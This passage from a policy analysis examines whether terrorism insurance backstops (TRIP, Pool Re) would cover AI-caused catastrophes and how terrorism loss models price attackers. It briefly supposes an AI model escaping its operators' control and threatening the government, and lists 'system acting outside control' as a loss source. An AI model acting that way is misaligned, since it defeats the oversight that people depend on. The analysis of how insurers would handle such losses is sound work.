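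### How the definitions treat cyberattacks

In its *Guidance Concerning Stand-alone Cyber Liability Insurance Policies* (2016), the US Treasury confirmed that TRIP applies to separate cyber policies if they belong to a covered line. The attack must still meet the whole definition. *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act* (Naamane, 2025), a statement for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, gives three reasons why many cyberattacks would not meet it. Stealing data or blocking a website may be neither violent nor dangerous. Many attackers want money and aren't trying to coerce the public or the government. The damage may also occur abroad, such as on an American company's overseas server.

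TRIP excludes professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in a company's services, and some cyber policies fall into that category. The Federal Insurance Office found that at least 11% of the American cyber market, by premium, is outside the lines TRIP covers. Software companies often insure their errors through professional liability policies, so TRIP might not support an AI developer's main policy even after a certified attack.

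Pool Re has covered some cyberattacks since April 2018, when it added physical damage and business disruption caused by "remote digital interference". Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cyber terrorism* (2017) announced the change. The interference must cause physical damage. For example, Pool Re would cover the damage and lost production if terrorists hacked into a factory and made a furnace explode, but not if they only erased the factory's files.

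### Five AI events

The table applies both definitions to five hypothetical events.

| Event | Would TRIP pay? | Would Pool Re pay? | Deciding element |
|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist group uses a model to help make a pathogen | Yes, where policies cover biological attacks | Yes, for property and lost business | Intent to coerce, then the terms of each policy |
| Criminals run ransomware with AI agents | No | Almost certainly not | The criminals want money |
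| A state attacks through AI tools | Possibly | Doubtful | Coercion, and exclusions for war |
| A faulty model update harms thousands of firms | No | No | Nobody intended harm |
| A model causes damage that no person intended | No | No | No human attacker |

The attackers' use of AI would not affect whether the pathogen attack qualifies, because neither definition depends on their tools. Releasing a disease to force a change of policy would clearly meet both definitions. An attack by a cult that wanted to kill everybody and made no demands would be a harder case, because the cult would not be trying to coerce anyone.

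Even after certification, TRIP would cover only a small part of the cost of an epidemic. TRIA leaves out life and health insurance, and many of the policies it does cover exclude biological attacks, though workers' compensation would pay for people infected at work. In Britain, Pool Re (2025) lists biological attacks and business interruption without physical damage among the risks it covers, but it would pay nothing for deaths.

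The ransomware attack would fail TRIA's test of intent even if it shut down a hospital and patients died. Pool Re could conceivably pay if a terrorist group carried out the attack to raise money, though it would still require physical damage. Nurse writes that the definition can include organisations with several purposes if at least some of their activities aim to influence a government by force.

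If a foreign state disabled an American power grid to get sanctions lifted, the attack might well meet TRIA's definition of terrorism. If the state accidentally damaged the grid while planting malware for use in a later war, that damage would probably not qualify. TRIA bars certification of acts of war only if Congress has declared the war, which it last did in 1942. The insurance policies are a bigger obstacle. Aon told the Treasury that insurers increasingly exclude or tightly limit cover for state cyber operations that could cripple a country. Pool Re also excludes war, and it isn't clear whether a foreign intelligence service would be an "organisation" under the 1993 act.

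In July 2024 a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The Federal Insurance Office calls this a "near miss" for the economy. Neither scheme would pay for a similar failure of a popular AI model, however large the loss. CSIS recommends a "TRIA-style backstop" for such failures, but TRIA's definition of terrorism would exclude them.

Unintended damage by a model would also fail to qualify because TRIA requires an act by an "individual or individuals". The Act doesn't define "individual", but in *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012) the US Supreme Court held that the word meant a human being in another federal statute. A model that escaped its operators' control and threatened the government would therefore probably not qualify, although its conduct might closely resemble terrorism. The Treasury Secretary could stretch the definition,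 since courts can't review certification, but insurers couldn't rely on that when setting prices.

### Would an AI exclusion carry over?

The terrorism cover that insurers must offer has to match the rest of the policy, so an insurer may leave out any risk the policy already excludes, according to the Federal Insurance Office. The office gives the example of nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological risk, but the same reasoning should apply to AI. If a policy excludes all injury caused by generative AI, the insurer need not cover such injury when terrorists use the AI to cause it. But an insurer could not cover ordinary AI accidents while excluding only terrorists' use of AI.

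If terrorists used a model to plan a bombing, the building's owner could probably still collect under a property policy with no AI clause. But the model developer's liability policy might exclude any claim from the victims. State law limits the effect of exclusions in some cases, such as workers' compensation, and some states also require insurers to pay for fire damage whatever caused it.

If insurers widely adopt AI exclusions, a government guarantee like TRIP would have few AI claims to reimburse, so Congress would also have to require insurers to offer AI cover. It did something similar in 2002, when TRIA voided the terrorism exclusions in existing policies.

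### Liability requires someone to blame

A property policy pays for a burnt warehouse whoever started the fire, but a liability policy pays only if the policyholder is legally responsible or settles the claim. Pool Re avoids this complication because it covers only property and the resulting loss of business, whereas TRIP supports several kinds of liability insurance. Certifying an attack under TRIP also creates a federal cause of action for the resulting injury and damage, but the courts still have to decide who is responsible.

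The families of people killed by the pathogen might sue the developer whose model helped make it. They might argue that the developer released the model with weak safeguards, but they would also have to prove that the model's help mattered. The developer could reply that the terrorists would have found the same instructions in a textbook, or that their crime broke the chain of causation. The terrorists would plainly be liable, but they would have no money to pay damages.

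One ruling could decide thousands of such cases. If the deaths led to $50bn of claims and the developer had a 30% chance of losing, the expected liability would be $15bn, but the actual bill would probably be close to either zero or $50bn. A pool would have to be ready to pay $50bn, and the victims would get nothing from it if the developer won.

The delay before liability claims arrive also fits badly with TRIP's timetable. TRIP calculates deductibles and the $100bn cap by calendar year, and the Treasury has to collect compulsory surcharges by fixed dates. Those dates could pass before the courts decide who owes what.

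### Channelling responsibility to one party

Nuclear law avoids much of this uncertainty by channelling, which means putting responsibility for an accident on one party. Under the conventions agreed in Paris in 1960 and Vienna in 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable without proof of fault, and victims generally can't sue the companies that designed the reactor or supplied its parts. The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 achieves something similar through insurance. Victims may sue a supplier, but the plant's financial protection covers whichever company the court holds liable.

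With channelling, victims know whom to sue, and insurers can put all their capacity into one policy for each plant instead of spreading it over separate policies for the operator and every supplier. But suppliers have less reason to be careful, unless the operator's contracts or a regulator require them to be.

With AI, one company may train a model, another may build a product on it, a hospital may use the product, and all of them may rent computers from a cloud provider. Responsibility could fall on any of these parties, whereas a nuclear plant has one operator and one site.

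- **Developers** are few, and they control a model's training and safeguards. An insurer could see its exposure to each model in one policy. But developers don't control what customers do with a model, and once they release one openly, they can't withdraw it.
- **Deployers**, the businesses that put AI systems to use, know the most about the setting and can keep a human in charge of important decisions. Many of them are too small to pay for a catastrophe, and one model failure would still produce thousands of claims. When criminals misuse a model, the criminals may be the deployers.
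- **Cloud providers** have large assets and can cut off a dangerous system. They know little about what their customers' models do, however, and people can run many open models on their own computers.

Developers seem the best choice to bear liability for very large losses that begin with the model. A law could channel liability to them only for losses above, say, $1bn and leave smaller losses to ordinary courts. Developers would also need a right to recover money from customers who deliberately removed safeguards, because otherwise careful developers would pay for losses caused by reckless users.

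Channelling doesn't remove the need to prove causation. Investigators can often trace radiation to its source, but they might need the developer's conversation records to show that a model helped plan an attack. If the attackers ran an open model on their own machines, there may be no such records.

### The US position in October 2026

The Trump administration wants to rely heavily on liability to keep AI safe, but it hasn't settled who should be liable. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former chief White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. President Trump, who has rejected new AI safeguards, said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand.

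On October 9 the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies that they must disclose incidents involving their models immediately and "remedy any and all harm". The warning followed the disclosure of a breach involving Anthropic. The task force didn't say what would happen to companies that failed to comply.

Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the federal government to enforce this. Courts have set few precedents on who pays when an AI agent causes harm or how careful a developer must be. Developers and users both influence what a model does, which makes it harder to assign responsibility.

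Congress would have to pass a new law to introduce channelling, but the administration prefers to rely on existing laws. Insurers will then learn what they owe only as courts decide individual cases. A government could still guarantee AI liability in the meantime, but it would be doing so before the courts had decided what that liability includes.

### What an unclear trigger cost after NotPetya

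In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. It infected more than 40,000 computers at the American drug company Merck, which put its losses at about $1.4bn. Merck had "all risks" property insurance that covered damage to data. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by governments, and the American and British governments had attributed the attack to the Russian military.

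In *Merck v. ACE*, a New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. The appeals judges held that the exclusion applied to military action, not to a cyberattack on a company that had no part in a conflict. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack and shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case. By then, the parties had spent heavily on lawyers. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies notes that the law on what counts as cyber war remains unsettled.

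TRIP would not have helped Merck's insurers, because the attackers' target was Ukraine and they weren't trying to coerce Americans. Even if the Secretary had certified the attack, the insurers could still have argued over the war exclusion, because TRIA bars courts from reviewing the certification decision but still lets them hear disputes about what a policy covers.

An official may also need a long time to decide. The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, almost eight months after the attack. The House bill to renew TRIP would give the Treasury 30 days after an event to announce that it is considering certification and another 90 days to decide, according to Hermann's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*. For NotPetya, the deadline to decide would have fallen in October 2017.

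Insurers want deadlines for certifying an act of terrorism because state rules based on a national model give them 21 days to decide on a properly documented claim, although they can ask for more time. In *The Process for Certifying an "Act of Terrorism"* (2015), the US Treasury objected to an inflexible deadline because investigators might not know in time who was responsible. Experts could also need more time to establish why a complex AI system failed.

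### Choosing a trigger for AI

An AI pool could pay after a named type of model failure, after losses pass a threshold, or after an official decides that an event qualifies.

The law could define covered events by type of failure, such as an update to a general-purpose model that disables at least 1,000 businesses within three days. Insurers would then know fairly well what they were covered for. But nobody can list every way future systems might fail, and companies would argue about whether the model or their own software was to blame. A list of failures would also miss much misuse, because a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen may have worked as its developer designed it.

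The Foundation for Defense of Democracies proposes that the government start paying when insured cyber losses across the industry pass a set amount, whatever the attackers' motive. It argues that TRIP's design doesn't fit digital losses, mainly because most cyberattacks on American companies aren't terrorism and because the insurance markets differ. TRIP restored cover that had almost disappeared, whereas insurers already sell cyber cover but are held back by accumulation risk. Like TRIP, the scheme would have a retention, cost sharing, a cap and recoupment. It would also exclude war and require insurers to share anonymised claims data.

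Not everyone agrees that such a programme is needed. State insurance regulators told the Treasury that the cyber market has no shortage like the one after the September 11 attacks, and an association of property insurers said that private companies were still developing solutions. In 2022, GAO recommended that the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security assess the need for a federal scheme, but the recommendation was still open in September 2025. The renewal of TRIP hasn't resolved the matter either. Senator Elizabeth Warren supports the renewal but considers cyber cover unfinished business (Recamara, 2026, *Warren backs TRIA renewal but flags cyber and NBCR as unfinished business*).

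A loss threshold would suit AI well because it could cover both the faulty update and the damage nobody intended. It would work badly if insurers excluded AI, though, because only insured losses would count. A disaster costing $100bn might produce $5bn of claims and never reach a $20bn threshold. The foundation's plan assumes an active insurance market, which AI doesn't yet have. The threshold would also need to count only losses with a common cause, or a year of unrelated copyright lawsuits could trigger a fund meant for catastrophes.

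An official who decides which events are covered can include ones that nobody foresaw, but insurers can't predict those decisions. The official's government would also have to fund any payout, and might face political pressure to pay or to refuse. GAO advises defining in advance the type and size of event a cyber programme would cover, which would leave less to an official's discretion.

The most workable trigger would probably combine a loss threshold with a finding that the losses had a common cause. Technical investigators with access to the developer's systems could make that finding, much as air accident investigators do. They would not have to establish anyone's motive. Property insurers could then claim from the pool within months, but liability insurers would still have to wait for the courts unless the law also assigned liability.

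## How terrorism modellers price an intelligent attacker

A pool that charges premiums needs an estimate of what the attacks it covers will cost. TRIP avoids this by charging nothing in advance, but Pool Re and private insurers have to set a price before an attack happens. For car crashes, an insurer can start from the average of past claims. That works badly for terrorism, partly because large attacks are rare and partly because terrorists change their plans in response to what their targets do.

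### Why a guard is not a sea wall

John Major, an actuary at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, said, "Storms will not change course after you build a seawall" (Insurance Journal, 2002). A terrorist who sees a new defence may pick another target, so guarding one building may only move the damage to another, whereas a seawall reduces the total.

Terrorists have responded to stronger defences by switching targets or methods. After al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in 1998, the US government spent several hundred million dollars strengthening other embassies or moving them to safer sites. In November 2003, terrorists scouted the relocated American mission in Istanbul but bombed the British consulate and the local headquarters of the bank HSBC. This example comes from *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA* (2005) by Gordon Woo, who works on catastrophe risk at Risk Management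 Solutions (RMS). RMS, now part of Moody's, builds loss models for insurers. Metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings, but *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) cites research finding that terrorists' switch to other kinds of attack roughly cancelled the benefit.

A single site's history is therefore a poor guide to its risk. A bank may have gone twenty years without an attack because of its guards, the police, or easier targets nearby. If the hotel next door installs barriers, the bank's risk may rise even though nothing about the bank has changed.

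### A game with two targets

*Advanced Techniques for Modeling Terrorism Risk* (Major, 2002) uses methods from wartime operations research, particularly game theory, which analyses choices whose results depend on what an opponent does. In such a game, a defender divides limited protection among many targets, and an attacker with limited means chooses where to strike. The defender does best by spreading protection so that every defended target offers the attacker the same expected result.

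In a simplified example with invented numbers, a defender has 2 units of defence to split between two buildings, worth $100m and $40m. An attack on building i destroys it with probability exp(−dᵢ), where dᵢ is the amount of defence there, and otherwise does no damage. The attacker sees the split and wants to cause the largest expected loss.

| Defence at the $100m building | Defence at the $40m building | Expected loss if attacked: $100m building | Expected loss if attacked: $40m building | Loss the attacker will cause |
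|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | $13.5m | $40m | $40m |
| 1 | 1 | $36.8m | $14.7m | $36.8m |
| 1.46 | 0.54 | $23.3m | $23.3m | $23.3m |

The last row shows the defender's best allocation. Setting the two expected losses equal, 100 exp(−d₁) = 40 exp(−d₂), gives d₁ − d₂ = ln(100/40), or about 0.92. Since the two defences add up to 2, d₁ is about 1.46 and d₂ is about 0.54.

Suppose all past attacks hit the larger building. A modeller who treated attacks like storms would put all the defence there and predict a loss of $13.5m per attempt. But the attacker would switch to the smaller building, and the expected loss would be $40m, about three times the prediction.

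With the best defence, the attacker gains equally from either building. If the defender could still adjust, the attacker would have to choose at random, with even odds, because the defender would respond to any preference by moving protection. The more valuable building would then be no more likely to be hit. But if the defender had less than 0.92 units of protection in total, all of it would go to the more valuable building, and the attacker would still prefer to strike there. Most ordinary buildings are roughly in the position of the less valuable one, since nobody guards them against terrorism and few terrorists would choose them.

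The game assumes the attacker knows a lot. A real terrorist may be able to count guards but can hardly measure how much each one lowers the chance of success, and even the defender may not know. The game also fixes how hard the attacker tries. When Zhuang and Bier (2007) let the attacker choose a level of effort, more defence could make the attacker try harder, to make up for the lower chance of success, or try less hard, because attacking had become less worthwhile. Major thought even a highly simplified model could teach insurers something, provided they also had access to terrorism experts.

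### The RMS model, from weapon to insured loss

Three modelling firms, AIR Worldwide, EQECAT and RMS, released their first terrorism models in 2002 (Guy Carpenter, *Terrorism Solutions Modeling*, 2014). RMS's model, launched that September, used game theory, advice from terrorism scholars and a list of about 1,500 priority targets (Insurance Journal, 2002). RMS's *Quantifying U.S. Terrorism Risk*, written for the debate on renewing TRIA before it expired in 2014, describes a later version with 35 types of attack and 9,800 targets around the world. Together they produce more than 90,000 simulated attacks, from a 600-pound car bomb to a nuclear explosion.

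The model then needs the chance that terrorists will choose each target. In a paper from the year of the launch, Woo, in *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment*, has experts rank cities into tiers and buildings into types, starting with those most attractive to al-Qaeda. Fame, symbolic value and the likely number of deaths all count. If C is the city's tier and T the rank of the building's type, the probability P that attackers choose the target follows

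log P = a − b₁C − b₂T.

The constant b₁ sets how quickly the risk falls from one tier of cities to the next, and b₂ does the same for types of building. If b₁ were log 3, a skyscraper in a second-tier city would be a third as likely to be targeted as one in a first-tier city. Analysts estimate both constants from past attacks, and from expert opinion where there are too few attacks.

Woo derives the formula from a game in which attackers choose targets at random so that defenders can't anticipate them. Because defenders protect famous targets most heavily, the formula shifts some attacks to other targets. Famous targets are still the most likely to be attacked, because extra protection brings diminishing returns. In the version RMS described for the TRIA debate, New York accounts for 41% of the country's average yearly loss from terrorism, and Chicago, Los Angeles, San Francisco and Washington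 together account for another 35%.

Terrorists also choose weapons. RMS assumes that they follow the path of least resistance, a principle that *Fifteen Years After 7/7* (2020) credits to the terrorism scholar Magnus Ranstorp. A group that can buy explosives will rarely build a nuclear device, which Woo thought would take dozens of people. Experts also judge what each group wants. The IRA could set off enormous bombs in London but gave telephone warnings, because it didn't want to lose its supporters by killing thousands of people. Al-Qaeda had no such restraint, so a model fitted to the IRA would have badly underestimated it.

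A single plot may involve several attacks at once, as on September 11. Striking in many places improves the odds that at least one attack succeeds, but it takes more people, any of whom may give the plot away. Early versions of the RMS model listed single attacks and combined them mathematically. According to Moody's, the successor model simulates more than two million events and includes multiple attacks explicitly.

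### Who controls how often attacks succeed

The hazard module of a terrorism model covers what attackers do and how often. In *Terror the Role of Technology and Analytics* (2019), Guy Carpenter's head of international model development calls this module particularly hard to make credible. RMS responds to this difficulty by arguing that, in countries with competent security services, the police and intelligence agencies largely determine how often attacks succeed, whatever the terrorists may want. An insurer that sells terrorism cover there is therefore mainly insuring against failures of counterterrorism.

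The argument depends on the size of the plot. Every conspirator has friends, relatives and telephones, and any of these may lead the police to the rest. In slides for American actuaries, Woo, in *Comparative Risk Assessment of Terrorism and Natural Hazards*, gives these chances that the authorities will stop a plot:

| People in the plot | Chance that the authorities stop it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26% |
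| 2 | 46% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 10 | 95% |

The figures fit a simple rule in which each member has about a 74% chance of not exposing the plot, so a plot of n people stays secret with probability 0.74ⁿ. For 19 people, the number of hijackers on September 11, that is about 1 in 300. Under this rule, the largest attacks are the least likely to succeed as long as they need large teams, though AI might reduce that need.

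A successful attack also lowers the odds of another soon after, because the government can respond by arresting suspects, closing borders and posting guards. It has no such control over hurricanes, four of which hit Florida in 2004. Woo models the response to attacks with two states of security, relaxed and strict. In his simplest version, large attacks succeed only in the relaxed state, at a rate of U a year. Each success moves the country into the strict state, which ends at a rate of V a year. The long-run frequency of successful attacks is then UV/(U + V). If U is 0.5 (one attack every two years) and V is 0.25 (strict security lasts four years on average), the country suffers an average of one successful attack every six years instead of one every two.

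Modellers still have to estimate the number of plots. RMS counts terrorism cases that ended in convictions, adds the few plots that the authorities missed, and consults a panel of experts. In 2012 it cut its estimate of large attacks planned in the United States from four a year to three. That change alone lowered the average annual loss by 19%, according to Guy Carpenter's *RMS Global Probabilistic Terrorism Model* (2014). The loss fell by less than the 25% cut in planned attacks, presumably because fewer successful attacks also mean fewer periods of strict security.

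To get a yearly figure from the two-building example, suppose terrorists make two attempts a year and the authorities stop 90% of them before they reach a building. The average annual loss is 2 × 0.10 × $23.3m, or about $4.7m. If the authorities stop only 80%, the loss doubles to $9.3m. If they stop 99%, it falls below $0.5m. An insurer's expected claims therefore depend heavily on differences in the interception rate that most people would consider modest.

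### From damage to a curve

After the model places a weapon at a target, the remaining steps are mostly engineering. Software simulates how a blast wave damages the surrounding buildings or how wind carries a toxic cloud. The model uses data on what stands nearby, what it would cost to repair, how long businesses would close and how many people would be at work. It then applies each policy's deductibles, limits and exclusions to the total damage to calculate the insured loss.

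These are some of the losses RMS calculated, before any policy terms:

| Simulated attack | Property damage | Workers' compensation | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-kiloton nuclear explosion, Chicago | $323bn | $207bn | 300,000 |
| Large anthrax attack, Philadelphia | $125bn | $91bn | 60,000 |
| Radioactive "dirty bomb", New York | $127bn | $0.1bn | Few |
| Sarin gas attack, New York | $12bn | $5bn | 2,000 |

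American property and casualty insurers had a combined surplus of about $600bn when RMS published these figures, so the Chicago explosion could have used up nearly all of it. The dirty bomb is expensive mainly because RMS assumes the government would keep people out of a large area until it met federal cleanup standards.

Finally, for each possible loss, the model adds up the frequencies of all the events that exceed it. This produces an exceedance probability curve, which shows the yearly chance of losing more than any given amount. In the two-building example with 90% of attempts stopped, the yearly chance is about 8% for a loss of at least $40m, about 2.3% for at least $100m, and under 0.1% for more than $100m. RMS found that terrorism in the United States was comparable to severe winter storms at the annual probabilities reinsurers usually look at, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 500. At much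 lower probabilities, it was comparable to hurricanes and earthquakes.

### From average loss to premium

A premium has to cover more than the average annual loss. Suppose an insurer covers only these two buildings. As in the earlier example of 10,000 policies, it must be able to survive all but the worst year in 200, and its investors want 8% a year on their capital. It must therefore be able to survive a $100m loss, which takes about $95m of capital beyond the expected claims, at a cost of $7.6m a year. Adding the expected loss of $4.7m brings the premium to $12.3m before expenses, of which less than 40% comes directly from the attack model.

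If the authorities stop only 80% of attempts, expected claims double but the premium rises by about a third, to $16.6m, because the insurer needs nearly the same capital either way. An error in the attack frequency therefore changes the premium by a smaller percentage than it changes the average loss. A real insurer would have other business, so it would need less extra capital for terrorism, and the frequency would affect its premium more.

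Insurers also charge more for uncertainty. In the RMS model, the standard deviation of a year's loss is nearly six times the mean, so an insurer that added 30% of the standard deviation to the mean would charge almost three times the expected loss. That loading covers the risk of above-average losses when the model is right. The insurer also has to allow for the model being wrong. If it thinks the share of attempts stopped is equally likely to be 80% or 90%, its expected loss is $7m, 50% more than if it assumed 90%.

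An insurer that has sold too much cover in one place can't solve the problem by adding a loading to its premiums. Most of the September 11 property damage occurred on about 16 acres, and Woo blames insurers for not tracking how much they covered there. Insurers now draw circles around likely targets and limit the property and employees they insure inside each. For example, an insurer might refuse to cover more than $300m within 400 metres of a landmark at any premium. Moody's sells software that finds where an insurer's cover is concentrated, and the US Treasury asks insurers what particular attack scenarios would cost them. The limits appeal to insurers in large part because setting them doesn't require an estimate of how often attacks happen.

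Pools have generally used much simpler prices. Pool Re long charged by zone, with the highest rates in central London. When Australia's pool began in 2003, it charged insurers 12% of their premiums for property in the centres of the biggest cities, 4% in other large urban areas and 2% elsewhere. Zones are cheap to run and hard to dispute, but Australia's highest rate was only six times its lowest. A model like RMS's would produce a much wider gap, because modelled risk falls steeply outside a few city centres, so owners in small towns pay more than their share. Zones also ignore most differences between buildings, so a pool has to add separate discounts to reward security.

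Insurers don't publish how much of their prices comes from models. Woo wrote in 2002 that insurers had traditionally let supply and demand set the price of terrorism cover. When people first discussed bonds that would pay for terrorism losses, they suggested that investors would want 12% to 20% a year. According to Woo, that range wasn't based on any quantitative analysis of the risk.

In America, market conditions still seem to set the general level of terrorism insurance prices more than the models do. Many insurers add no charge for terrorism, though any of the models would give most of them a positive expected loss. Aon puts the fall in property terrorism prices since TRIP began at 80%, far more than the 19% cut in modelled losses in 2012, though other revisions to the models may have contributed. Competition and free federal reinsurance probably explain much of the rest. Evan Greenberg,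 then chief executive of the insurer ACE, said that without TRIA neither his company nor any other he knew of would offer the cover. Models probably matter more for the difference in price between a Manhattan tower and a Kansas warehouse, and for how much cover an insurer will sell on either.

### Can anyone assign a probability to a decision?

Many analysts outside insurance use a shorter method, defining risk as threat (the chance of an attack) × vulnerability (the chance that an attack succeeds) × consequence (the damage if it does). For example, a 5% yearly chance of attack, a 40% chance of success and $1bn of damage give a risk of $20m a year. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 works on terrorism risk, found that most define it through these three factors.

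Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that such formulas can misdirect security spending, partly because their factors depend on one another. Suppose a building's guards are alert half the time, when no attack can succeed, and careless the other half, when 80% of attacks would. The average vulnerability is 40%, as in the example, but a patient attacker waits for a careless day, so the true risk is $40m.

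In 2010, Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the use of conventional risk assessment for terrorism. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, whether the risk is terrorism, a flood or a failing machine, and that expected loss is a useful first indicator of risk. Brown and Cox (2011) replied with a series of counterexamples in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*.

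In the simplest example, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. Terrorists who learn of the ranking avoid the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they look too difficult. They carry out the third instead, so a ranking that may have been accurate when the experts made it is now wrong.

Another example does not depend on a leak. Terrorists can attack one of two ports, A or B, and everyone agrees that an attack would succeed with probability 30% at A and 60% at B. A successful attack on an undefended port kills a million people. The defender can cut that to 100,000 at one port or to 200,000 at each. Under the standard analysis, the defender predicts an attack on B, because B looks better to the terrorists, and puts all the defence there.

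But suppose the terrorists can find out beforehand whether an attack on B would work. There is a 60% chance they learn that it would, in which case they attack B. Otherwise they attack A. Defending only B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Defending both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. A defender relying on the original probabilities would make the worse choice, even though they were correct, because they didn't account for what the attackers would learn.

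Even good statistics on past attacks can be misleading. Brown and Cox illustrate this with an invented record in which some attackers are better trained than others.

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

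Attack B is easier for both groups, and attack A looks dangerous only because the elite attackers usually chose it. A defender who sees only the totals will strengthen defences against A. That would push the elite attackers towards B, where they succeed nearly twice as often.

Ezell and Andrew Collins answered in a letter, which Brown and Cox quote in their response, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011). Ezell and Collins accused them of repackaging limitations that Ezell and colleagues had already acknowledged. They argued that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the alternatives would work on real problems. Brown and Cox replied that analysts can't account for information they don't have, and that one counterexample refutes a general claim. They also cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding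 that experts predicted political events slightly worse than chance.

Brown and Cox's examples establish that the formula can mislead, but not how often it does so in practice. Tetlock's later work found that some trained forecasters do much better than chance on questions about the coming year. The dispute is also about where a government should put its guards, which is a harder question than the one facing an insurer with policies on both ports. That insurer cares less about which port the terrorists choose than about how many attacks succeed, but an insurer that covers only port A faces the same problem as the government.

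The criticism only partly applies to the RMS model, which lets attackers move away from protected targets. Hidden information is still a problem, because the model's experts can only guess what terrorists have learned. Adversarial risk analysis makes such guesses explicit. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, by Rios and Rios Insua, rejects the usual game theory assumption that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs. The defender describes a range of possible attackers, each with different preferences and beliefs, and works out what each would do. The share of them who choose an attack becomes its probability. In one example, a defender deciding whether to put undercover marshals on flights gives an 80% chance to one class of attacker and 20% to another. The result depends on how accurate those percentages are, but a critic can see them and change them.

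### Nuclear terrorism and the limits of estimation

The guesses matter most for attacks that have never happened. Downes and Hobbs collected published estimates of the yearly chance of a nuclear terrorist attack, which ranged from one in three billion to more than one in two. RMS expects a one-kiloton explosion in Los Angeles to cost $230bn. Applied to that figure, the lowest estimate gives an average annual loss of about $77 and the highest gives $115bn.

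The range of estimates is probably slightly narrower than this, because the highest one covers a decade rather than a year. It comes from a 2004 book by the political scientist Graham Allison, who thought a nuclear terrorist attack on America more likely than not over the following ten years. That works out to about 7% a year, still more than eight orders of magnitude above the lowest estimate. The decade passed without such an attack, which is some evidence against Allison's estimate but doesn't help to determine whether the annual probability is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

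Some of the estimates break the attack into steps and give each a probability. The nuclear security scholar Matthew Bunn put the yearly chance that a terrorist group would try to buy nuclear material on the black market at about 30%, and the chance that it would succeed at 20%. Only two groups, al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, were known to have tried, and both failed. Bunn acknowledged that this was very little evidence. Downes and Hobbs think such models are most useful for showing where experts disagree. They call nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk", meaning that any number is speculation, and contrast it with conventional terrorism, where analysts have tens of thousands of past attacks to study.

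Insurers have mostly reached the same conclusion, and their terrorism policies almost always exclude such attacks, according to RMS. Warren Buffett considered nuclear terrorism virtually inevitable and barred his insurance companies from covering it, according to NDU Press (2018).

### What later attacks showed

Some later events fit the models well. By RMS's count, only three major plotters in the United States got past the authorities between the September 11 attacks and the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013. All three worked more or less alone, and their bombs failed. The Boston bombers were two brothers, and Woo observes that two relatives expose a plot to fewer outsiders than two strangers would. In 2014, RMS's *Managing the Changing Landscape of Terrorism Risk* lowered the expected frequency of large attacks in Britain, Canada, Denmark, Ireland and Italy, because they had become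 steadily rarer as intelligence agencies grew.

The modellers were less good at predicting which targets and methods attackers would choose next. RMS added more railway and subway stations to its list of targets after terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004 (Claims Journal, 2004). In 2018 it updated the model to reflect the rise of lone attackers (RMS, 2018). Both kinds of attack are consistent with terrorists taking the path of least resistance, but so is almost any attack on a poorly guarded place, so the principle gives an insurer little help in predicting the next one.

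The rule in Woo's table fails worst on large plots. It gives a plot of even fifty people almost no chance of surviving, yet on October 7, 2023, thousands of attackers led by Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel, which has some of the most capable security services in the world. Woo could fairly answer that the rule describes small cells hiding among a population that might report them, whereas Hamas governed the territory where it prepared. The rule also assumes that authorities will stop any plot they discover, but Israeli intelligence had obtained an outline of the plan and judged it beyond Hamas's abilities.

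The engineering parts of the models are more reliable, because modellers can use experiments and past explosions to check what a given bomb does to a given building. In August 2003, an 800-pound car bomb went off about 25 metres short of the entrance to the Marriott Hotel in Jakarta. Blast models suggest it would have done about one and a half times as much damage at the door. An error of that size matters much less than an error about whether the bomb arrives at all. Damage estimates are less reliable for anthrax or radioactive dust, where the cost depends on the wind and on how clean officials require a district to be before people return.

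The estimate of attack frequency remains the weakest part of the models, and more years of data improve it slowly. The United States has gone about 25 years without a terrorist attack that killed 500 people or cost $1bn, RMS's threshold for a large one. If the rate has been constant, that record is good evidence only against rates higher than about one attack every eight years. It is compatible with one every ten years and with one every thousand, and an insurer's average annual loss would be a hundred times larger at the first rate than at the second.

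## Where attacker models fail for AI

Terrorism models rely on six assumptions about attackers that strongly affect the price of cover. The table shows whether each one holds for the three ways AI could cause a catastrophic loss.

| Assumption | Misuse by people | Malfunction | System acting outside control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers are few and costly | Failing for cyberattacks, weakening for biological attacks | There are no attackers | Fails, because copies are cheap |
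| Security services stop most large plots | Weaker if plots need fewer people | There is no plot to stop | Depends on the developer's monitoring |
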